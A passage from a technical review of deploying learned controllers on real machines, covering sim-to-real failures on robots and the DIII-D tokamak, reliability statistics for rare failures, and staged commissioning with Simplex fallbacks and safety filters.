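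Error in the regression also adds uncertainty to the measured saving. Ali and colleagues accept a baseline model only if its CV(RMSE) is at most 15 per cent and its bias at most 5 per cent. If each day's error is 15 per cent, the average over 30 independent days has a standard error of 2.7 per cent. But hot days come in runs, and the model's errors do too. If the correlation between errors on successive days is 0.5, the 30 days provide only as much information as about 10 independent days, and the standard error rises to 4.7 per cent. A measured saving of 10 per cent then has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 19 per cent. A 5 per cent bias in the baseline could by itself account for half of that measured saving.

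The mix of conditions can even decide which controller looks better. Lazic's team split their comparison by the temperature of the incoming water and the server load:

| Conditions | Cost with PID | Cost with predictive control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder water, low load | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Warmer water, low load | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Colder water, high load | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
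| Warmer water, high load | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

At a site that spent 85 per cent of its time in the first condition and 5 per cent in each of the others, predictive control would cost about 4 per cent more than PID. The costs in the table come from the controller's own objective, which penalises the squares of fan speed and valve opening. The same comparison in dollars showed a saving of only 6 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate comes from a version that controlled the air temperature at the servers directly.

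### Learned control, tuned rules and predictive control

The argument for learned control is that some interactions in a cooling system are hard to cover with rules. In the commercial buildings, the old rules kept the condenser-water setpoint constant, while the learned controller varied it with conditions and usually set it to a lower temperature. Physics models of buildings are expensive to build and maintain, and the controller did this without one.

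A simple rule could also vary that setpoint with the weather, so some of the 9 and 13 per cent might be available without a neural network. Google's operators learned new practices from the 2016 recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, and practices that people can describe can be written into the rules. A fair test would give an engineer the learned controller's logs and time to improve the rules before comparing the two again.

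Model-predictive control is a stronger competitor. In the Indiana house it saved 18.1 per cent, with an interval of 4.4 to 30.9, so the data don't show a clear difference from the learned controller's 20.9 per cent. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, which saves heating energy however good the controller is. Occupants reported discomfort three times with the learned controller, while comfort remained acceptable with predictive control. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new installation in a single house would take about six days of work with the learned controller and nine with predictive control, including four days of instrumentation for either. In the commercial buildings, agreeing on the constraints alone took a lot of work with the facility managers.

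Zhan and colleagues found that their offline method used less energy than predictive control in a small test room. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. The room had only one cooling unit, so the test could not show whether a learned policy is better at coordinating many units, its main supposed advantage.

Mulayim's team also cites a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of predictive control saved over 50 per cent and reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent. Failures there often came from communication errors between the software and the building rather than from either control method.

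## Failures on real hardware and how they were traced

A transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to the simulator's physics, such as the communication errors in the commercial test building. The best evidence for a suspected cause comes from changing it alone and finding either that correcting it stops the failure on the physical system or that adding it to the simulator reproduces the failure. Several of the best-documented cases lack this evidence.

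### Actuators and delay

*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes training policies for Ghost Robotics's Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Training in the standard simulator produced a slow walk, but the real robot fell immediately.

One fault was in the simulated motor controller. A real controller measures the motor's current angle and applies torque in proportion to the error. The physics engine instead solved for a motion in which the torque was proportional to the error at the end of the time step. For example, if a simplified motor moves by three times the end-of-step error, a 1-degree error shrinks to a quarter of a degree. If it moves by three times the error at the start of the step, as with a real controller, the error becomes 2 degrees in the other direction, then 4 degrees in the original direction, and keeps growing. High gains can therefore be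 stable in such a simulator but cause oscillation on the robot.

The team replaced this controller with a model of an ideal electric motor, whose torque is proportional to current. The simulated robot then walked, but the real one often sank to its feet or couldn't lift them, because a real motor's torque levels off at high current. After the team added this saturation to the model, the simulated motor matched a real one driven along a sine wave.

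The standard simulator also had no delay. To measure the real delay, Tan and colleagues sent a motor a pulse lasting one time step and timed how long the resulting movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor controller but typically 15 to 19 milliseconds, or two to four of the policy's control steps, for the computer running the policy.

To test these corrections, they trained 100 controllers in each of three settings, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns from each setting three times each on the robot. All the chosen controllers did well in simulation, but those trained in the standard simulator did poorly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. Controllers trained with pushes in the corrected simulator performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay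 made the controllers fail.

*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) supports the diagnosis with a test in simulation. When a Minitaur policy trained with the proportional motor model ran in a simulator with the more accurate model, the simulated robot tended to sink, much as the real one had.

The cause of the failures on ANYmal is less certain. Hwangbo and colleagues say the legs shook probably because the simulator did not model delays properly. Their physical model already included several delays and ran the actuator's real control code, but a spring-driven joint's response time depends on the size of the movement, which makes delays hard to tune by hand.

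An actuator can also run short of power. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, a 2025 paper on Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot, compares two policies accelerating from standstill towards 4 metres per second, one trained with fitted simulator parameters and one without. The knee commands and torques matched the simulation more closely for the policy trained with the fitted parameters. The paper attributes the remaining mismatch to limits on power distribution, which its model left out.

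### Inputs that differ from those in training

Even with the corrected simulator, some of Minitaur's trotting policies transferred to the robot and others didn't. The team then removed the eight motor angles from the policy's inputs, leaving only the body's tilt and rotation. Policies with the larger set of inputs scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. With the smaller set and randomized training, the robot stayed upright for the full six seconds or so in all nine runs. Tan and colleagues believe, but did not test, that the larger set made the robot less likely to encounter inputs similar to those in training.

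On the DIII-D tokamak, the source of a measurement changed between training and use. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained a policy to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. Rotation affects the plasma's stability. The policy adjusted the power and torque of the heating beams, the microwave heating and the gas supply. The simulator used for training was a set of 25 neural networks trained on about 18,000 past shots.

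The rotation profiles in those data came from Zipfit, software that fits smooth curves after a shot. Zipfit can't run in real time, so on the machine the policy received noisier estimates from a program called RTCAKENN. The team had tried training the simulator on RTCAKENN data, but the data were too noisy for it to learn well.

On shot 203022, the policy took over at 1.5 seconds and responded sensibly when the target changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds, but a steady offset remained. When Sonker and colleagues ran the policy in the simulator with a similar sequence of targets and Zipfit profiles, tracking was noticeably better. The policy adjusted the actuators in similar directions to those on the real machine but by very different amounts, which they attribute mainly to the different profile estimates.

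This explanation is plausible, but the simulated and real runs also differed in other ways. The simulator had no actuator delays, its target changes came at 2.25 and 3.25 seconds, and some of the real microwave sources and beams had problems during the session. A better test would add the recorded difference between the two estimates to the policy's simulated inputs and check whether the same offset appears. Training included random noise on the inputs, but it averaged zero, so it could not prepare the policy for a constant discrepancy.

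The proposed remedy, which the team has not tested, is to train with the Zipfit profiles as privileged information, as in teacher-student training. An integral term might also help, but only if the offset appears in the real-time estimate. If RTCAKENN's estimate is too high, an integral term would hold the plasma more precisely at the wrong rotation.

Image processing can cause a similar mismatch. *Learning to Fold* describes a 2026 competition entry for folding clothes with a two-armed robot. Its policy came first in the simulated round but did not work on a real robot without further training. The entrant found that the network could perfectly distinguish images shrunk directly to 224 pixels from images shrunk in two stages, a difference irrelevant to folding. He is fairly confident that reliance on such details caused much of the failure. He had little more than a week for the real robot,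 so he fine-tuned the policy instead of testing that explanation.

### Gaits that exploited the simulator

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) tested how well gaits optimised in simulation worked on a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. In each of ten runs, an evolutionary algorithm searched for the gait that covered the most ground in ten seconds. The best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred much better than others.

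Because the gaits had only two parameters, the team could map their whole range, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. In one corner of the map, gaits that did very well in simulation barely moved the real robot, but many other gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both. The simulator was therefore good enough for finding a useful gait, provided the search avoided the regions where the simulation was wrong.

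Mouret and colleagues attribute the mismatch between simulation and reality mostly to slipping feet and unstable gaits, both hard to simulate. Their remedy doesn't require knowing the cause. Every 20 generations, the robot tried the gait that differed most from the others. A simple model trained on these trials predicted how closely the real and simulated movements would agree, and the algorithm then favoured gaits that travelled far in simulation and had good predicted agreement.

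With about ten real trials per search, this method found gaits that went about equally far in simulation and on the robot. They also went further on the robot than gaits from any other method tested, including direct optimisation on the robot with 20 trials. However, the method sacrificed some performance, as it did not find the best possible gait, which covers about 1,500 millimetres.

Policies can also exploit the errors of a learned simulator. In *Robotic World Model*, a 2025 paper on neural-network simulators, policies often exploited small model errors and became overconfident, which led to more than 20 collisions on average during online training. These tests used a second simulator in place of a real robot, partly because such collisions would be dangerous on hardware. As with sliding along walls in Habitat, the fault appears only when the policy runs outside the simulator it was trained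 in.

### Contact, wear and individual machines

In *ECO*, a 2026 paper on energy-efficient humanoid walking, high gains in the ankle controllers made the robot unstable when a foot touched the ground. The paper attributes this to sensor noise. Lowering the gains made the ankles more compliant and improved robustness in real tests. Like the gentler controllers in the delay example, the lower gains made the robot less sensitive to the simulator's errors, without changing the simulator's contact model.

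Tracing the cause of wear can take several attempts. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a joystick. The plastic gears in its motors wore out, so the team switched to metal ones. Then the joystick wore out, although the same model lasts for years when people use it. The team traced the joystick's wear to jerky movements caused by a high proportional gain in the motors' PID controllers.

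They lowered that gain and raised the integral gain, but then if a motor was slow to reach its target, the integral term kept growing until the current spiked and someone had to restart the motor by hand. A program now briefly cuts the torque when the current gets too high. With these changes, the robot ran for weeks without significant wear. A simulator that didn't model wear would have given no reason to avoid jerky commands.

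Javed and colleagues also moved policies learned on one of these robots to another of the same design, and performance dropped significantly. The policies had learned on real hardware, so errors in a simulator's physics can't explain the drop. Javed and colleagues conclude that policies should keep adapting on the machine they control. The final evaluation of the clothes-folding policy also used a robot that the entrant had never had access to. A team that plans to install one policy on many machines therefore needs to test it on more than one.

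The machine itself can also change. DIII-D has had several upgrades over more than a decade, and Sonker and colleagues note that repeating an old shot's commands no longer reproduces the shot. Their training data mix all these versions of the machine.

### Failures without an established cause

During shot 203022, the rotation near the plasma's centre also jumped after the second target change, then returned towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without any action by the policy. The team looked for two known kinds of plasma instability and found no clear evidence of either, so the cause remains unknown. Nobody has diagnosed the drift on EXL-50U's shot 10311 either. Subbotin and colleagues offer an explanation for the boundary shift in the first DIII-D shape-control test, but nobody has isolated its cause.

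*UniBYD* describes a 2025 system for robot hands that succeeded in over 95 per cent of simulated trials but only 62 per cent of real ones. The paper rules out one possible cause of the gap, an artificial aid that helps the simulated hand early in training, because training phases it out completely before the end. The gap could still come from contact, sensing, delay or the hand itself.

### A diagnostic order

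These cases suggest starting an investigation with checks that need only existing logs and leaving those that use more plant time for later.

1. **Replay the logged commands in the simulator.** If the simulated plant departs from the recording, the dynamics are wrong. If it follows the recording, the fault is more likely in the policy's inputs or in timing. Replaying the actuator commands from shot 203022 would help separate errors in the learned model from errors in the profile estimates.
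2. **Compare the timing.** Replay can miss a short delay that ruins a feedback loop, so the delay needs its own measurement, such as the pulse test on Minitaur. It should cover the whole chain. On the joystick robot, about 165 milliseconds passed between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick responding, not counting the time a neural network would need to choose an action. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the control software should also match on both sides, down to the rate at which it runs.
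3. **Compare the sensor distributions.** The averages, spread and persistence of each input should match between simulation and plant under similar conditions. Another useful check is to train a small classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the policy may have learned to depend on the same differences.
4. **Swap one component at a time.** The engineer adds one suspected fault to the simulator and checks whether the plant's symptom appears, then corrects that fault, retrains and returns to the plant.
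5. **Run the baseline controller on the same day.** If it also performs worse than its own records, the plant has probably changed. If it performs normally, wear or a broken sensor is less likely, though the learned policy may use sensors that the baseline doesn't.

The fourth step can mislead when there are two faults. Minitaur would still have failed if only the motor model or only the delay had been corrected. An engineer who undid each unsuccessful correction before trying the next would have wrongly ruled out both faults. It is safer to keep every correction that measurements support until the policy works, then remove them one at a time to see which ones mattered.

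The baseline test needs planning in advance, because repairs or a change in the weather can remove the evidence by the next day. It also shows whether the learned policy is worth the effort. Minitaur's learned gallop was slightly slower than Ghost Robotics's hand-designed one (1.18 against 1.21 metres per second) but used 35 per cent less power.

### Why published success rates are not base rates

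The literature doesn't show how often transfers fail, because a team whose robot falls over usually corrects the simulator, tries again, and then describes the policy that worked. *AGILE*, a 2026 paper on training humanoids, reports that all five of its tasks transferred to hardware. That count excludes earlier failures, which the paper attributes to badly modelled actuators and contact, and to policies too aggressive for real motors.

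Suppose 100 teams attempt a transfer and 30 succeed. If 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures are published, readers see 24 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of 77 per cent. These publication rates are invented, and nobody can correct for the real ones without knowing how many attempts went unpublished.

Selection also happens within a paper. Minitaur's nine successful runs came from the three best of 100 controllers, so they are little evidence of how the other 97 would perform. The three were chosen by a stated rule that used only simulated scores. But a team that tries many policies on the robot and reports the best inflates its result much more. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, a 2025 paper, proposes choosing among fully trained policies by their estimated worst-case performance, as an alternative to what its subtitle calls "cherry-picking".

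The most dangerous failures are also likely to be missing because careful teams don't run policies they expect to break the machine. Kumar and colleagues never tested plain randomization on their robot, and the neural-network simulator's colliding policies never trained on a real robot. Skipping such trials is sensible, but it makes hardware results look better than an average policy's would.

Selection distorts comparisons within a paper less, provided every version went through the same selection. The Minitaur tests, for example, are good evidence that modelling motors and delay matters, but they don't show how likely a new robot is to walk. Papers that report whole series of runs are also more informative. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* used more than 100 training runs to test design choices that earlier work typically left unstated, and found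 that some widely used defaults can be harmful.

Readers need to know how many policies a team trained, how many it ran on the hardware, how it chose which to run, and how it counted aborted trials before they can judge a reported success rate. A team's log of every attempt, including those that broke a part, is a better guide to how its next transfer will go than the published average.

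## How much simulation can prove about rare, dangerous failures

A log of every attempt is a good guide to failures that occur once in ten or a hundred runs. A failure that could wreck the plant or kill someone has to be much rarer to be acceptable, so even a complete and accurate log will probably contain none. How much a log without failures proves depends mainly on how many runs it covers.

### What a clean record proves

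Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial can be an hour of operation, though on a tokamak the natural trial is a whole shot. The policy that cooled two Chinese server rooms for more than 2,000 hours caused no temperature violations, which bounds their rate at 1.5 per thousand hours. That bound still allows about 13 violations a year. It also assumes that the hours are independent and resemble future operation, so 2,000 hours of mild weather wouldn't bound the rate during a heatwave.

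To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, a controller would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite such a requirement for civil aircraft, of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. It formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software should not be exempt where every other risk is quantified.

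Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first and sixth bug removed. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

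A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so test hours from before the fix are weaker evidence about the system after it. This is a bigger problem for a learned policy, because retraining can change its commands in every situation.

They also calculated that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A plant that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. An engineer can be much more confident than this only if they were already confident before the test.

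In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive, day and night at 25 miles an hour, to support three claims about its death rate. The last row comes from the journal version of their study.

| Claim | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
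| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Death rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 5 billion | 225 |

Even these distances are optimistic. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the first test without a death, and one ten times safer would have a 74 per cent chance. Driving the 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing the improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would need only about 4 million miles without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars could complete the first test in six weeks, but all of them would be on the road before the result was known.

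### How simulation seems to escape the limit

Simulators can run faster than real time and in many copies. The simulated navigation robots completed the equivalent of 40 hours of real driving in less than a minute. A thousand computers running at that speed could simulate three billion hours in under two months. Tokamak simulators like the one for TCV are far too slow to simulate that many hours.

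Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set this result aside because flight-control computers take ten or more inputs a second and someone has to check whether each output was correct.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. It makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the disturbances $x$ in normal operation and $q(x)$ the density used for testing. The estimated failure probability is

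$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

If the tests make a disturbance 1,000 times too common, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, this weighting corrects exactly for the oversampling, provided $q$ gives some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure.

Suppose 25 independent, normally distributed random pushes act on a machine during a run. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the machine fails if they add up to more than 25. That total is five standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 350 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10 per cent. If the tests instead draw pushes with mean 1, about half the runs fail. Weighting each failure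 by $e^{12.5-\sum x}$, where $\sum x$ is the sum of the pushes, corrects for the changed mean, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

Choosing a good $q$, however, requires knowing roughly where the failures are. If the machine also fails when the pushes add up to less than −25, the true probability of failure is twice as high. Tests with a mean push of 1 would almost never produce such a run, so the estimate would be half the correct value, and its calculated error would still look small.

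Adaptive stress testing searches for the failures by keeping the policy under test fixed and having a reinforcement learning algorithm choose the disturbances at each step. The algorithm receives a bonus for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, usually proportional to the negative logarithm of their probability. It therefore looks for the most likely way to fail, unlike the adversary in robust training, which may use any disturbance within its limits. In the example, the best solution is 25 pushes of slightly more than 1 each. A single push of 25 would also cause a failure, but its probability density is lower by a factor of $e^{300}$, so an engineer who tested only large single shocks would miss the most likely failure.

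The search does not estimate the probability of failure, and it may miss failures. It is mainly useful for finding plausible failures that engineers can then fix or try to reproduce under safe conditions.

### Why simulator error takes over

Both methods rely on the simulator's model of the disturbances being correct. If each push in the example has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is nearly ten times as high. If the standard deviation is right but each push has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the machine fails in 1 run in 665 instead of 1 in 3.5 million. Simulators commonly treat sensor noise as independent from one step to the next, so this error is easy to make. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but does not correct errors in the disturbance model.

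An omitted failure mode is worse. Suppose simulation gives one failure per million hours, but the simulator leaves out a way in which the plant can fail, such as a valve that sticks when it is cold. The plant has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. Simulation provides no evidence about the valve, so only the real hours count, and

$$\text{failure rate} \;\le\; \underbrace{10^{-6}}_{\text{simulated modes}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{3}{1000}}_{\text{omitted modes}} \approx 0.003 \text{ per hour}.$$

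The second term is 3,000 times the first, so reducing the simulated rate to one per billion hours would barely change the total. Reducing the second term to one per million hours would take three million clean hours on the plant.

An engineer may reply that the simulator probably omits nothing important. Littlewood and Strigini show how to include such a belief. If $A$ is the assumption that the simulator is complete, a cautious estimate counts every case in which $A$ is false as a failure:

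$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

Over 1,000 hours, the simulated failure probability is 0.001. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure of $A$ can claim only that the failure probability is at most 0.051, and would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure before the simulated figure contributed more to that bound than the doubt about $A$. A track record can't easily justify that much confidence. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no opinion and sees $n$ successes in $n$ attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take 998 earlier simulators, all comparable and all complete.

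Methods that combine simulated and real trials to estimate average performance don't solve this either. They rely on the correlation between simulated and real results, which nobody can measure if no real trial fails.

### What makes a simulator credible

No test can show that a simulator is complete, so engineers document how far they have checked it and for what purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, separates several questions that people often treat as one.

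Verification determines whether the program correctly implements its specified equations. One common check is to halve the time step and see whether the results change. Validation determines how accurately the simulator represents the real system for its intended uses. Calibration, which the standard defines separately, means adjusting parameters until the output matches a recording. The factor of 2.3 in the EXL-50U simulator was a calibration by that definition.

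The comparison data, called the referent, can come from the plant, a similar machine or a more detailed simulator. NASA adapted this definition from V&V 10, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for computational solid mechanics. Agreement with a more detailed simulator is weaker evidence, because both simulators may omit the same effect.

Uncertainty characterization identifies the sources of error and separates natural variation from lack of knowledge, which matters for rare failures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bearing has enough friction to make a machine fail about once every 1,000 hours, and that otherwise the machine never fails. Averaging over the friction values gives an initial rate of one failure per million hours. But the installed bearing's friction is fixed, so the machine's actual failure rate is either about a thousand times higher than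 that average or zero. Measuring the friction would be far more useful than running more simulations.

Finally, the standard distinguishes the uses an organisation has formally permitted from the use someone actually makes of the simulator. A statement of permitted use such as "validated for plasma shape control" is too vague; to be usable, it would need to name the machine, the range of currents and pressures, the quantity predicted and the acceptable error. NASA's revised companion handbook (2025) adds an appendix on such statements and guidance on applying the standard to AI models, which is relevant to simulators learned from logs. SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, proposes a qualitative credibility level to help engineers and decision-makers discuss the evidence. Such a level can support a decision to run the next test, but it isn't a failure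 rate, so it can't replace the 3/1000 in the calculation above.

### Going beyond the tested conditions

A NASA standard defines a simulator's domain of validation as the range of inputs over which it agrees with the reference it is checked against. Dangerous failures mostly lie outside this domain, because people avoid collecting data on them. The standard recognises that people can use simulators outside the domain, but good agreement inside it is not enough to justify doing so.

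The feedback loop with a gain of 400 tolerates a delay of up to 3.4 milliseconds. Tests at 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds would all be stable, and a simple rule fitted to those results would predict stability at 5 milliseconds, where the loop fails. The delay equation predicts the limit, but before relying on it, an engineer would check that it also predicts how much more slowly oscillations die out as the delay approaches 3.4 milliseconds, and that no new effect, such as a saturated motor, appears on the way. Component tests can often go further than tests of the whole plant, because a motor on a bench can run until it saturates without endangering the robot.

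Engineers traditionally establish a safety margin by testing a structure under a heavier load than it will carry. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this relies on continuous behavior and a stress that testers can identify, and that software usually has neither. A particular combination of ordinary inputs can make software fail. A neural network's output usually varies continuously with its inputs, but it can vary steeply, and the largest disturbance may not be the hardest one for the network to handle. A policy that works in double the expected wind may still fail in much lighter wind when the sun shines into its camera.

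### Combining several kinds of evidence

Developers combine simulation with other evidence, such as physical arguments, component tests and monitored operation. Littlewood and Strigini think the combination justifies more confidence than any one part, but they expect only a modest improvement. The size of the gain depends largely on whether the safeguards and tests can fail for the same reason.

Butler and Finelli give an example with three separately written programs that vote on each output. Each program fails once in a million inputs and receives one input a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more coincide during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they are not, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. A year of testing can't establish that the failures are independent, because if coincident failures occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year would still pass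 without one about 92 per cent of the time.

Experiments have mostly contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still find clear evidence that using several versions increases reliability to some extent.

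Different simulators can share the same error. If a sensor offset caused the learned policy's large X-point error on DIII-D, as the team suspects, neither the training simulator nor the independent one included that offset.

A run-time monitor raises the same problem. Suppose a policy fails once every 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000. If the monitor's errors are independent of the policy's, an undetected failure occurs once in a million hours. But if 1 per cent of the policy's failures come from a broken sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate is about 11 times as high.

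It is better to measure how often the monitor misses the policy's failures than to assume that the two fail independently. The rate of undetected failures is the policy's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the monitor misses. Engineers can bound the policy's failure rate at one per 1,000 hours by running it on the plant for 3,000 hours without a failure. They can bound the monitor's miss rate at 1 in 1,000 by deliberately causing 3,000 failures, in simulation or on a test bench, and checking that the monitor catches them all. Together these tests support a rate of one undetected failure per million hours, with at least 90 per cent confidence because each bound can be wrong 5 per cent of the time. This takes a thousandth of the plant hours that a direct test would need. However, the bound on the monitor holds only if the deliberate failures resemble the real ones,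 so it does not cover failure modes that nobody thought of.

Physical limits can prevent some of those failure modes. If a heater is too weak to damage a vessel even at full power, no policy can damage the vessel with it, whatever the simulator omits. The engineer still has to show that the heater's power rating is right and that nothing else can add heat, but those claims are much simpler than one about every possible behavior of a neural network.

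Monitored operation adds operating hours on real plants, which are the only direct evidence about unknown failure modes. A hundred similar plants could accumulate three million hours in about three and a half years. Operators can pool those hours only if the plants run the same policy under similar conditions. Retraining the policy separately for each site often improves performance, but it would leave each plant relying mostly on its own hours.

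## Putting a learned controller on a hazardous plant

While a learned controller builds up operating hours on a hazardous plant, something else has to keep the plant safe. Engineers therefore give the learned controller authority in small steps, keep a simpler controller ready to take over, and leave the existing emergency shutdowns in place.

### Commissioning in stages

The table gives a workable order. A policy that fails an exit test goes back at least one stage.

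| Stage | Entry test | Exit test | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop: the real control computer runs a simulated plant | Policy meets its targets in a simulator it did not train in | Commands arrive on time; every injected fault triggers the fallback | Lost messages, wrong units, crashes | Errors in the simulated plant |
| Shadow operation: the computer only logs the policy's commands | Live measurements match the format and timing used in training | Weeks of varied conditions with no command that experts consider unsafe | Unfamiliar inputs, false alarms | How the plant would have responded |
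| Advice: an operator enters or rejects each command | Experts accept the logged commands | Accepted commands have the predicted effect; engineers can explain the rejections | Response to accepted commands | Response to rejected commands; behaviour without a person in between |
| Short takeovers under supervision | Fallback recovers the plant from the edge of the permitted range | A preset number of takeovers without an unplanned intervention | Instability, delay, rough handovers | Slow drift, seasons, rare faults |
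| Limited authority: long runs within narrow limits | Monitor and limits work during takeovers | A full cycle of weather, feedstock and maintenance | Wear, conflicts with other controllers | Behaviour outside the limits |
| Wider use: limits relaxed one at a time | Fallback can recover from the wider range | None; monitoring continues | Problems in the new range | Failures too rare for the hours so far |

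In shadow operation, the plant follows the old controller, so a policy with an integral term can accumulate error that it has no way to correct. Suppose the old controller holds the chilled room at 22.5 °C and the policy's target is 22 °C. The policy's commands for more cooling have no effect, and its integral term grows for weeks. When the policy took control, it would command full cooling. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the term at the handover so that the policy's first command matches the old controller's last.

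Having a learned controller advise a human operator works only on slow plants. An operator can judge a recommended valve setting every 15 minutes, but a tokamak plasma can escape control within milliseconds, so tokamak teams have to go straight from shadow operation to letting the controller run the plant for short periods.

The 3/n rule helps to decide how many takeovers to run. If 60 in a row pass without an unplanned intervention, the intervention rate is below 5 per cent, with about 95 per cent confidence.

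### Simplex and the state the fallback inherits

In the Simplex arrangement, a run-time monitor watches the plant and switches from the learned controller to a trusted fallback when danger is near. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, as the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, and all three can be far simpler than a neural network. Each application needs its own switching rule. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update software on running systems.

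That rule depends on which states the fallback can still recover from. In the unstable plant used earlier to explain residual policies, deviations grow by 20 per cent per step, and the actuator is too weak to bring back a deviation of 0.75 or more. A monitor that switches at 0.7 can be too late, because the worst possible command from the policy takes the deviation from 0.5 to 0.75 in a single step. If the fallback's first command takes effect one step late, the monitor has to switch below 0.50. The threshold falls to 0.29 for a two-step delay and 0.12 for a three-step delay. With a four-step delay no threshold works, because the worst commands take the deviation from zero to 0.81 in that time.

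Proving in advance that the fallback is safe from every state is often too hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it can verify a safe sequence of fallback commands from the resulting state. Otherwise it carries out the last sequence that passed this check.

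The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it switches back at the same threshold it used to switch away, control can flip between the two controllers, so the plant should first return well inside the recoverable range. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds such reverse switching and retrains the neural controller online, but on a hazardous plant that retraining would produce a controller nobody has commissioned.

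### Safety filters

A safety filter adjusts the policy's commands instead of replacing the policy, and ideally leaves safe commands alone. It requires the set of states from which the plant can still be kept safe. Reachability analysis calculates this set by working backwards from the forbidden states and ruling out every state from which no available command can keep the plant out of them. The result is exact for the model, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

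A control barrier function is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands $u$ that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The margin $h$ may shrink no faster than in proportion to its current value, so it stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative. The function qualifies only if every state in the safe set has an available command that meets the condition.

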